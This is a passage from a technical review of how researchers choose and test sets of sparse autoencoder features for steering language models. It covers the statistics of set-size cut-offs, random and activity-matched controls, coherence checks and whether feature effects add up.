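For survival instinct, Wang and colleagues also varied the number of features. The success rate was low with about five or fewer features, passed the original vector's at 13, peaked at around 15 to 20, and then fell. The evidence for this peak is weak because each behaviour had only 50 test questions. The refined vector's 88% and the original vector's 78% represent 44 and 39 answers, and the 95% interval for 44 out of 50 is about 76% to 94%.

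The fall could have happened even if the later features were good, because the vector u is an average of directions and gets shorter as the set grows. If the directions have length one and an average cosine similarity of 0.1, u has length 0.53 with 5 features and 0.38 with 20. The push from u therefore gets weaker unless the researchers raise α₃ as they add features.

They tuned the number of added features and the strengths separately for each behaviour. For corrigibility (accepting correction), they show 25 combinations of two strengths, with success rates from 86% to 98%. Their main result for that behaviour is also 98%, so they may have used the test questions to choose the strengths.

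### Choosing by effect

All these methods use activations or descriptions to guess what steering will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations generally cannot determine this. Ordinary prompts show a model's response only to the activation patterns they produce. Steering can push activations in a direction that no prompt has moved them, and two models that behave the same on every prompt could respond differently.

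Their alternative, called attribution, uses the model's gradient ∇F, which gives the effect of a very small change in each activation on an output F, such as the log-probability of an answer. For a change Δ to the activations, the predicted effect is

Δ · ∇F

averaged over prompts. This takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, gradients predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear probe. Sets chosen by attribution also had larger average effects on new prompts when ablated than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes. "Larger" here ignores direction, so this does not establish that they steer better towards a chosen behaviour.

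In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed that probability, but ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Steering with each candidate feature individually is slower but tests larger changes directly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* for features that SpARE had selected, often more than 50 in a layer. In two layers of Gemma 2 9B, some single features corrected more answers than the whole set did. In one of those layers, the most useful feature ranked fairly low, so a top-k rule would need a large k to include it, which would also bring in many weaker features.

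Key Path Identification (KPI) looks for a smaller set in four steps:

1. In each of a range of layers, take the 10 features with the highest mutual information among those more active when the model answers from the passage.
2. Steer with each one separately on 10 examples. In its own layer and each later one, record the five features whose activations rise most, and draw links from the steered feature to them.
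3. Rank the candidates by how many links point to them. A high count means that many other candidates help to activate the feature.
4. Steer with the top-ranked features individually on 200 examples to find the most effective one. Its layer becomes the key layer, and the final set consists of top-ranked features in that layer and earlier ones.

Later layers tend to have more links because more features come before them. KPI corrects for this by moving the key layer back if a top-ranked feature in an earlier layer has a stronger effect. The final sets had 8 to 15 features.

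Zhang and colleagues tested KPI on questions where the unsteered model had ignored the passage. The table gives the percentage of these questions that the steered model answered from the passage.

| Dataset | Model | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | Llama 3 8B | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Swap | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| NQ-Swap | Gemma 2 9B | 69.5% | 79.3% |
| Macnoise | Llama 3 8B | 55.7% | 63.8% |
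| Macnoise | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| Macnoise | Gemma 2 9B | 43.0% | 75.8% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18%, from 56.7% to 66.8%, or about 10 percentage points. Much of this comes from Gemma on Macnoise. Without that result, the averages are 59.4% and 65.0%, a relative gain of about 9%. They attribute SpARE's low score on Macnoise to steering the wrong layers, so the gain there is not clear evidence that smaller sets are better.

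KPI's advantage over SpARE is more consistent for side effects. On questions that the models had already answered correctly from the passage, average accuracy was 97% with KPI and 85% with SpARE. When the researchers steered every token during MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, SpARE reduced accuracy to 23–30%, which is about the level of guessing. Accuracy was 60–67% with KPI and 64–70% without steering.

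KPI also gives some support for using feature sets instead of single features. On Macnoise, Gemma's eight features worked better together than any of them did alone, even though the researchers tuned the single-feature strength separately. But the researchers did not match the length of the vectors they added. They steered with single features at twice their highest recorded activation, and with each feature in the set at 0.9 times. If the decoder directions have length one, a single feature adds a vector of length 43 to 177. Ignoring what happens between layers, the eight together add a vector of length about 120 if they are perpendicular and 310 if they all point the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that the most similar features in neighbouring layers had similar directions, so the combined length may be well above 120.

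### Allowing for features already in the set

Top-k selection scores each feature separately, so it may pick several that have the same effect. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, instead adds features one at a time, judging each by what it contributes to those already chosen.

The method records how often each feature is active in ordinary outputs and in examples of the wanted output. If these rates are p and q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence for that feature is

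H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero when the rates are equal. Morise uses the SAE to estimate how steering would change the total divergence, and approximates the change as

t·z + ½zᵀQz

where z contains the features' weights, t gives the initial effect of each feature, and Q describes how the effects level off and interact. At each step, the method adds the feature that would reduce the total most. It excludes features that would move the activations too far from general text.

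Suppose three features have t values of −1, −0.9 and −0.5, and each has 1 on the diagonal of Q. The first two have an interaction of 0.9, and the third doesn't interact with either. Separately, the features could reduce the divergence by 0.5, 0.405 and 0.125, so a top-2 rule would choose the first two. But once the first feature is in the set with its best weight of 1, the second has a remaining effect of −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, so the third is the better one to add. The joint model of overlapping pathways in the cow infection data worked similarly.

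Morise tested the method by steering models towards seven types of question, such as requests for evidence or for alternatives. With 100 features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the model asked the intended type of question 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 85.8% for a top-k method. In layer 31, the figures were 94.6% and 88.4%, but most of that difference came from questions about scope (92.5% and 59.5%). Plain prompting averaged 82.0%. Each steering figure uses the best strength that kept the questions well formed, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

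The experiment tests only which 100 features to use, and Morise did not search thoroughly for the best set size. In a separate safety experiment, six of the ten features that influenced the steering most had no obvious connection with safety. They responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", so searching the feature labels for safety would probably have missed them.

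### Auto Steer

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes all these choices automatically. A user describes a behaviour, such as being funny, and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds the features that distinguish them, and optimises their activations.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions. A language model gave each answer two scores out of 5, one for how well it showed the behaviour and one for coherence.

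| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it greatly reduced accuracy. When Sprejer and colleagues used it to make the smaller model humorous, only 32% of the model's answers were correct. Steering with many features was also still unreliable. Behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5 under every method, so an attempt usually either worked completely or failed. Without a comparison with single features or smaller sets, it is unclear whether the loss of accuracy came from the number of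 features, the choice of features or the steering strength.

### Cut-offs in gene sets and feature sets

Choosing the k with the highest success rate makes the result look better than it is, just as choosing the gene-list cut-off that gives the most significant pathways does. Suppose 15 values of k all have a true success rate of 60%, and a researcher tests each on a different 200 prompts. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the highest of the 15 measured rates will average about 66% by chance. Using the same prompts for every k reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A gain of one or two points, like most of those from NIFS, is hard to interpret unless the researcher chose every setting on prompts separate from those used to measure the gain.

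Steering can't avoid a cut-off as easily as gene set enrichment analysis can, because the researcher has to decide which features to change. But if the weights fall gradually, as they do for the neighbours in NIFS, a borderline feature matters less than it would under an all-or-nothing rule.

Another option is to fix a stopping rule in advance. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding SAE features that represent concepts in images, keeps the smallest number of features, up to 64, that gives a classifier 95% of the accuracy it gets from all of them. It measures accuracy on images kept out of training and logs every number it tries. For steering, the rule should use steering success on new prompts, because features that detect a concept well often steer badly. *ESSI* also saves time with a binary search, which assumes that adding features never makes the result worse. Adding features can make steering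 worse, so researchers would have to test the whole range.

A boundary-sensitivity report for a feature set should contain:

- the candidate features, the score and the rule for choosing k, all fixed before the final test
- success and side effects at every size tried, starting with the best single feature, with the strength retuned each time and the length of the combined vector
- a final result, with a margin of error, on prompts that played no part in choosing k
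- the full spread of results when features just outside the set replace its lowest-ranked members
- how much the membership changes with a different sample of examples, a different threshold or a second SAE.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the selection with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 candidate features per layer. Out of 200 answers, the resulting sets corrected 148, 150, 140, 146 and 135 respectively in Gemma 2, and 114, 141, 139, 136 and 132 in Llama 3. Llama's result depends on having more than five candidates per layer, while Gemma's varies less. With 15 or more candidates per layer, 60% to 80% of the selected features were the same as with 10. They kept the final number of features fixed at 10 for Gemma and 15 for Llama, so these figures don't show the effect of changing the size of the set.

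## Testing feature sets against matched random sets

Steering with a set of features may change a model's behaviour only because any intervention of that size would. Researchers can check this by repeating the experiment with random directions or with other features. Gene-set researchers call this kind of comparison a competitive test. Four studies from 2026 did this, and in each the chosen set had effects that the random ones did not, but none of the four sets proved to be a good way to control the model.

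### The steering grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen organise their experiments as a steering grid. Each row is a feature, a set of features or a random direction to steer with, and each column is a steering strength. Researchers who check a feature's label by steering usually test one feature at one strength, which is a single cell of the grid.

The researchers' main model, the small Qwen3-1.7B, tends to talk about consciousness and the nature of reality when asked what fascinates it. The researchers identified this habit by checking its answers for eight philosophical words, such as "existence" and "meaning". At least one appeared in 82% of its answers to open-ended questions, but in only 0.3% of its answers to practical ones. The researchers looked for features that were more active in the philosophical answers and chose three, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder.

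They then amplified these features while the model wrote a tomato soup recipe, explained how a car engine works or described how to change a flat tyre. The table shows how often "consciousness", "reality", "existence" or "philosophy" appeared in the answers. The size of the push takes into account the three features' combined length of 1.91.

| Amplified | Strength | Size of push | Answers with philosophical words |
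|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature | 500 | 500 | 0 of 45 (0%) |
| Philosophy feature | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 of 45 (55.6%) |
| All three features | 500 | 955 | 32 of 36 (88.9%) |

Most of the gap between the set and the single feature disappears when the pushes are nearly equal, although at equal strengths the set seems to do something one feature cannot do at all. The 95% intervals for the nearly equal pushes (75% to 96% and 41% to 69%) do not overlap, but they are valid only if the answers are independent, and the answers come from only three prompts. The comparison also uses only one of the three features, which may not be the best for producing these words.

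Neither condition produced good recipes. The set's answers had about a third of the usual variety of words, and all 36 failed a check for repeated phrases and limited vocabulary. A single feature in Llama 3.1 8B gave the best example of adding a theme to otherwise normal text. Amplifying it put words about minds and intelligence into 50% to 80% of the practical answers, depending on the prompt, and 83% of the answers passed the same check.

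Varying the strength also exposed problems with the labels. When asked questions such as "Are you sentient?", Qwen normally included a disclaimer about being an AI 87.5% of the time. Amplifying the self-disclaimer feature should have raised this rate, but the rate fell to 34.4% at strength 500 and to zero at 1,000. The model wrote about its deep contemplation instead, often repeating itself. By contrast, moderately suppressing a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%, with no loss of variety. A label that seems right at one strength can therefore be wrong at another, and a set has several labels that could be wrong in this way.

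### Suppressing three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried suppressing the features. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at a strength of −500 left the practical answers intact. When they suppressed all three, some answers kept their layout but lost their content. A tomato soup recipe included the line "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)", and instructions for changing a tyre contained codes such as "(CCL)". They call this placeholder text and counted it with an automatic detector.

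| Suppressed | Strength | Outputs with placeholder text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three chosen features | −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.8% to 18.7% |
| Philosophy feature | −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.2% to 6.0% |
| 50 random directions, one at a time | −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Five other sets of three features | −500 | 0 of 360 (0%) | 0% to 1.1% |

The pushes are all about the same size, so size alone cannot explain the difference. But suppressing any three features that practical answers depend on might have the same effect, and the random directions don't rule that out. The five other sets test this with features that were all active on the practical prompts but had no special connection with the philosophical answers. Each set had about the same combined length as the original. The researchers fixed the selection rule before running the test.

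Reading the flagged outputs sharpens the contrast with random directions. Of the six flagged outputs from random directions, three were ordinary text in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)", two were repetitive loops and one was borderline. None of the seven from the chosen set was ordinary text in brackets, but those seven came from only three of the six prompts, and four were recipes.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what we count. If the question is whether the chosen set is unusual among sets, each control set counts once, however many outputs it produced. With K controls, a p-value based on rank cannot be lower than

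1 / (K + 1)

The chosen set produced placeholder text at a higher rate than any of the 50 random directions, the worst of which produced it in 2 of 48 outputs. The p-value is therefore 1/51, or about 0.02. The chosen set also had a higher rate than all five other sets, but with so few sets the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Pooling the five sets' 360 outputs makes this evidence look stronger than it is. As with gene shuffling, neither p-value measures whether the result would hold for new prompts.

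The outcome measure also favours the chosen set. The detector looks for capitalised codes in brackets and for numbers written like "Vc. 100+", and both patterns occur in that set's outputs. Another set could do just as much damage in a different way and score zero. On a standard test for broken text, the chosen set had the lowest rate of the six, at 4.2%, compared with 8.3% to 54.2% for the others. The controls therefore support the claim that these three features cause an unusual kind of damage, but not the claim that they cause more damage than other sets.

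Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features work jointly. Each helps the model fill in the content of an answer, they argue, and if one is lost, the other two can make up for it. The comparison at equal strength fits this well, but the comparison at equal push is weaker evidence because the intervals for the set and the philosophy feature overlap slightly.

In the other two models, the size of the push explains more of the difference. Suppressing three features in Llama broke 5 of 24 practical answers, while suppressing one at the same strength broke none of 30. When the researchers matched the size of the push, the single feature broke 3 of 24 and random directions broke none of 120. In Gemma, amplifying three features at strength 200 broke 58.3% of practical answers, while amplifying one broke none. But the three features together produced a push of about 345, and the single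 feature broke 38.9% at strength 400.

Even solid evidence that the features work together would not make the set useful for steering. Someone who wanted Qwen to talk less about consciousness would want its answers on unrelated topics, such as soup recipes, to stay the same. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at −1,000 already reduced the share of open-ended answers with philosophical words from 93% to 9%, although it also made the text more repetitive.

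### What the coherence checks missed

The standard test for broken text flags an output if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. It flagged none of the practical answers written with the three features amplified, even though they had lost about two-thirds of their variety. The model was reusing whole phrases, which the test does not detect.

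Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore divided the number of different words in each output by the total number of words, then compared this ratio with the ratio for unsteered answers to the same prompts. This measure detects repeated phrases but misses other failures. When they suppressed the three features at −1,000, variety was 95% of the unsteered level, yet the standard test flagged 30.6% of outputs.

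Another common check scores steered text by how poorly the unsteered model predicts it. Gibberish usually scores high, but repetitive gibberish can score low because it is easy to predict. Amplifying one feature produced strings like ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings," which the rule about repeated words missed because of the commas. This text scored only 1.3 times as high as normal text, while the contemplative answers scored 6.8 times as high, although some of them were fluent. The researchers had planned to use a cut-off at twice the normal level, which would accept the gibberish and reject the real change of style.

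The surprise measure still has some use, since it rose to 4.4 times its normal level on the placeholder text. The safest approach is to use several measures and read a sample of the outputs. No human raters assessed the text.

### Ablating 200 features linked to hallucination

Earlier work on Gemma 2 found features that distinguish people, films and places the model knows about from those it doesn't. Such features might help a model answer when it knows something and decline when it doesn't. Vicentino's 2026 workshop paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, tested this idea on Qwen3.6-27B.

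The best single feature distinguished known from unknown names fairly well, with a detection score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing, but steering with it did not change how well the model's refusals matched what it knew. Vicentino then ablated a set of 200 features, 0.3% of the dictionary, and compared the effect with that of ablating random sets of the same size. The chosen set's effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations from those of the random sets.

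Vicentino had a language model check the answers and found that, despite the apparent success, the steered model was declining less often but giving false answers instead. For names it was supposed to know, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, correct answers fell from 8% to 0%, and the share that was neither fell from 30% to 23%. Vicentino concludes that a significant difference from random sets is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a useful mechanism.

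Random sets matched only in size are also a weak baseline for ablation experiments. If 100 features are active on a token, a random 0.3% of the dictionary will include an average of 0.3 of them, so ablating most random sets would leave that token unchanged. Ablating almost any set of frequently active features would have a larger effect, even if the set were unrelated to hallucination.

Che and Li (2026) examined the original feature for unknown names in Gemma 2 2B in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* Strong steering with it increased the share of non-answers to 400 questions from 33% to 79%. In a second experiment, they changed the feature's value only at the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised non-answers by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while setting it well beyond that range raised them by 12 points. Strong steering may therefore work through parts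 of the model that the feature does not normally affect.

### Controls matched on activity

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a better control when studying in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In one task, the prompt establishes that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find". The model then reads a list of random words that includes those two and has to answer "find". The pairings are arbitrary, so the model can't rely on what it learned in training.

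The feature set for each of four tasks contained the features of Gemma 2 2B that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of examples, consistently across different prompts. Each task had one set from each of three SAE designs, which differ in how they limit the number of active features. The sets had 4 to 78 features.

They then ablated each set on questions the model had answered correctly, so accuracy without ablation was 100%. They also ablated 20 control sets of the same size, whose features had similar activation frequency and strength. The table gives five of the 12 results. The last column is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the control sets.

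| Task and SAE design | Features | Accuracy, chosen set | Accuracy, control sets | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairings, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% | 75.2 | 19 |
| Invented rules, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% | 74.2 | 16 |
| Translation, TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% | 25.3 | 42 |
| Word pairings, ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% | 16.9 | 4 |
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% | 2.6 | 6.5 |

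The chosen set did more damage than the average control in all 12 cases, so activity at the right moment alone does not explain the result. The hallucination study's 4 to 8 standard deviations are a poor guide to the size of its effect. As the last two columns show, a gap of 2.6 percentage points in the copying task is 6.5 standard deviations, because the control sets all had nearly the same small effect.

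Hoang and colleagues tested each gap by checking whether the average of the controls differed from the chosen set. This test is too lenient, because even an ordinary set can pass it. With 20 controls, a set only half a standard deviation below the average control gives a t-statistic of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2, which is significant at the 5% level. Adding more controls would increase the t-statistic. In a rank-based test, a set that beats all 20 controls has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. The chosen sets here were at least four standard deviations from the average control, so the conclusion still holds.

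The matching can't be exact either. Every feature that met the 90% rule went into the chosen set, so the control features were all somewhat less consistently active. This difference is unlikely to explain a 75-point gap, but it could affect the small gap in the copying task.

These ablations show that the model depends on something in the set, though perhaps not on every feature. They don't provide a way to steer the model towards a particular answer. When Hoang and colleagues ablated features one at a time, the effects on the next token mostly had no common direction across prompts. This makes sense for a feature that helps to copy a word, because the word changes from prompt to prompt.

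The sets also overlap. With the TopK design, the copying set has five features and the word-pairing set has nine, and Hoang and colleagues report an overlap that works out to four shared features. Ablating the features for one task would probably harm performance on the other.

### Truth features and controls matched on size

A probe is a direction that researchers train to detect a property in a model's activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked whether the features that best match a probe are the ones that affect the model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to give false answers about factual statements, such as statements about which country a city is in. Their probe distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

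The researchers ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each decoder direction matched the probe and by how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. They then ablated three sets of equal size: features that ranked highly on both lists (the shared set), features that ranked highly only for the probe, and random features.

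With 16 features, the shared set changed 13% of the answers, and with 54 it changed 27%. The probe-only features changed about 6% and the random ones 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared set changed 12.2% of the answers, the probe-only set 8.5% and the random set 1.0%. The shared set's advantage over the probe-only set was therefore smaller on new statements.

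The probe-only set is a more useful control than the random one, which barely affected the model. Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much each ablation removed. The 16 features closest to the probe accounted for 13.9% of the length of the activations and the 16 shared features for only 5.7%, yet ablating the shared features changed about twice as many answers. The amount removed therefore cannot explain the shared features' larger effect.

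The probe was still useful for choosing features. A set of 16 features chosen using both the probe and each feature's activity changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 12.1% for the shared set in the same test. Ablating the whole probe direction changed 18.1%.

Ablating a set of features can change a model's answers without improving them. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. The ablation changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers, so it did push the model towards "False", but less one-sidedly than the raw counts suggest. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which means that 74 of the 90 changed answers went from correct to wrong.

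The coherence check could not detect this. It counted any output of "True" or "False" as coherent, so every set scored 100%. Like the hallucination study, this experiment needed a check of whether the answers were correct.

The share of changed answers peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126. Both rankings ignored whether a feature pushes towards "True" or "False", so the lower-ranked features partly cancelled the effect of the others. A random control would not have revealed this, because even the full set changed far more answers than random features did.

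### Which claims each control supports

| Compared with | A clear difference supports the claim that |
|---|---|
| The unsteered model | changing these features affects the output |
| Random directions of equal length | the direction of the push matters as well as its size |
| Equally many random features, ablated | these features matter more than typical ones, most of which are inactive |
| Equally many features matched on activity | these features matter more than others that are just as active |
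| The best single feature, with an equal push | several features can do something that one cannot |

Only the last comparison tests whether a set is better than a single feature. Of the four studies, only Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's comes close to making this comparison, but they used the top-ranked feature without establishing that it was the best single feature. The other three show that certain groups of features matter, but one or two features in each group could cause most of the effect.

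None of these controls shows that an effect is useful. A set's effect can differ from random because it produces false answers, broken recipes or lower accuracy, so usefulness has to be judged with the outcome measure. The controls also don't test whether a set's name is right. Readable labels are weak evidence that it is, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with randomly fixed parts scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

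Che and Li tested the further claim that the model itself uses the features to produce the behaviour. They copied feature values between two natural prompts, which avoids extreme strengths. They used a published set of 147 features that a very small model, Pythia-70M, uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. Copying the features' values from a prompt about one nurse into a prompt about several nurses shifted the model's preference towards the singular verb. Across 232 such pairs, the shift was 95% of the natural difference between the prompts, and copying in the opposite direction removed 95% of that difference.

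Copying the single feature for unknown names between matched questions produced only 12% of the natural difference, and that could have been chance. This result and the one for verbs come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that sets work better than single features. The verb result also depends on how the researchers write the values into the model. A method that reproduced the requested values more exactly shifted the preference by only 80% of the natural difference.

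## Predicting a set's joint effect from its members

A set of 16 features has 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible subsets, far too many to test in most experiments. If the features' effects added up, a researcher could measure each feature once and predict the effect of any subset. Enrichment tests based on single-feature effects would also be a good guide to joint steering. Experiments from 2026 suggest that adding up the effects predicts the joint effect well when researchers remove features that are already active, but much less well when they steer.

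### Why effects may not add up

An SAE's decoder is linear, so changing two features changes the activations by exactly the sum of the two separate changes. The activations then pass through the remaining layers, which are not linear. Suppose F is the model's output, such as its preference for one answer over another, and a and b are two changes to the activations h. If F is smooth and the changes are small, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain is

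F(h + a + b) − F(h + a) − F(h + b) + F(h) ≈ aᵀHb

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply F curves. Doubling both changes roughly doubles each separate effect but quadruples this interaction, so small changes add up better than large ones. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that interactions between a model's components grow with the size of the change and are negligible where the model is nearly linear.

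The output can also change abruptly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes moving the activations gradually from one prompt's values to another's. The output barely changed until the activations crossed a boundary. If two features each push the activations halfway to the boundary, neither has much effect alone, but together they change the answer. If either feature can push the activations across alone, adding the other makes little difference.

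Whether the effects of features add up also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds of an answer. If the log-odds start at −4, the answer has a probability of 1.8% with neither feature, 12% with one and 50% with both, so the pair seems to do far more than the sum of its members. If they start at 0, the probabilities are 50%, 88% and 98%, and the second feature seems almost redundant. In both cases, the effects add up exactly in log-odds but not in probability. Many steering studies report success rates, so a set may seem to do more or less than the sum of its members just because of where the model started.

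### The additivity residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how far effects are from adding up. For each prompt, they take the most active features at one token in one layer, keep a subset S of them and remove the others:

h(S) = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ  (summing over the features not in S)

Everything else in the activations stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The later layers then run as usual, and g(S) is the resulting score for some behaviour. The best additive prediction of this score has the form

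a(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ  (summing over the features in S)

where θᵢ is the individual effect of feature i. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that this prediction leaves unexplained:

residual = average of (g(S) − a(S))² / variance of g(S)

If the features don't interact, a set's joint effect is the sum of its members' individual effects. A pairwise model improves on this sum as a prediction by adding a term for each pair of features in the set.

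The table shows two invented pairs of features, A and B.

| Features kept | Score, redundant pair | Score, complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B only | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Additivity residual | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For the redundant pair, the interaction is 0.35 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0 = −0.25. The best additive prediction is 0.0625 with neither feature, 0.2375 with one and 0.4125 with both, so it is off by 0.0625 in all four cases. Dividing the average squared error, 0.0039, by the variance of the four scores, 0.0192, gives a residual of 0.20.

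The complementary features do little alone but a lot together. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a meaning that depends on a pair of features. Its SAE's decoder has terms for combinations of features, and the term for "coffee" and "star" corresponds to Starbucks. The complementary pair also has a residual of 0.20, because squaring the errors removes the sign of the interaction. The residual measures how badly individual effects predict the joint effect, but it cannot distinguish redundant features from complementary ones.

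It also matters whether we add or remove the features. Adding either redundant feature raises the score by 0.30, and adding both raises it by 0.35, less than the sum of 0.60. The eight Eiffel Tower features may have been redundant in this way. But if we start with both features, removing either lowers the score by only 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.35, more than the sum of 0.10. The joint effect of features that can substitute for each other is therefore smaller than the sum of their individual effects when we add them, and larger when we remove them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the same explanation for the damage from suppressing their three features together.

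### Removing sixteen features

Ma and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six behaviours, including repeating a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features and measured the model's response to 384 random subsets. They fitted their predictions to 256 of the subsets and tested them on the other 128.

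Individual effects explained most of the variation. The median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

A low residual could simply mean that the later layers are nearly linear over this range, in which case any set of directions would give a similarly low residual. To check this, Ma and colleagues used random rotations to replace the 16 feature contributions with 16 mixtures of them that covered the same part of activation space and had the same total. The rotations also preserve the average squared size of the removed part, so the comparison does not favour features with smaller contributions.

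The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated directions in all 18 settings, typically by a factor of about two. The largest differences were in Mistral, where the residual for subject–verb agreement was 0.022 with SAE features and 0.120 with rotated directions. In the same model, the residuals for comparing numbers were almost identical (0.065 and 0.066).

Part of the gap may arise because one of the 16 features is responsible for most of the effect. A single feature that is either present or absent always has a residual of zero, however nonlinear the model is, so a set dominated by one feature will have a low residual. Rotation will raise it by spreading that feature over many directions. The result supports using SAE features as the units for such predictions, but it doesn't show that each one represents a meaningful concept.

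Individual effects alone ranked the test subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and measured order. Adding pair terms raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 settings. Pair terms also did better than an equal number of randomly chosen three-feature terms, so the gain did not come just from having a more flexible model.

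These results come from fairly late layers. In the earliest layers that Ma and colleagues examined for three of the behaviours, the residuals were between 0.11 and 0.28. The residuals were usually smaller in later layers, partly because a change made there passes through fewer layers before it reaches the output. The researchers also used different features for different prompts, changed them at only one token, and measured the effect only on the next token. Steering usually involves changing the same features throughout a long answer, where early effects can alter everything the model writes afterwards.

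Gene pairs also behave additively most of the time. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) analyzes an experiment that increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes in cancer cells. Adding the two genes' separate changes in log expression predicted the effect of a pair better than any of seven AI models did, including Geneformer and scGPT. Only 5,035 of 124,000 measurements (4%) clearly departed from the sum. The effect was smaller than the sum in 2.3% of measurements and larger in 0.6%. A later review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes it as unsettled whether such models are useful for these predictions, because they do better on some other measures.

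### Steering with sixteen directions

Ma and colleagues then steered Llama 3.1 8B with 16 published SAE features that other researchers had selected for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each feature was in a different layer and had a fixed strength. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions with each of 1,024 combinations of features, then used the results from half of the combinations to predict the accuracy of the rest.

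| Prediction | Residual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | 0.64 | 0.587 |
| Individual effects and pairs | 0.39 | 0.779 |

Individual effects explained only about 36% of the variation in accuracy, compared with more than 90% in the removal tests. Adding pair terms improved the predictions a lot overall, but the rank correlation fell in four of the 14 subjects, perhaps because the pairwise model has 137 coefficients and can fit patterns that don't hold for new combinations. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry and fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for law. These figures measure how well we can predict a combination's effect, not whether combining features makes the model more accurate.

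Steering is probably harder to predict for several reasons:

- **Range.** Removing features takes away something the model was already using, while steering can push activations beyond their normal range.
- **Layers.** The removal tests changed one layer. In the steering test, each feature after the first acted on activations that the earlier features had already altered.
- **Measurement.** The removal tests mostly measured gradual changes in the model's preference between answers. Accuracy changes only when a different option comes out on top, so a feature may have no visible effect until another has brought two options close together.

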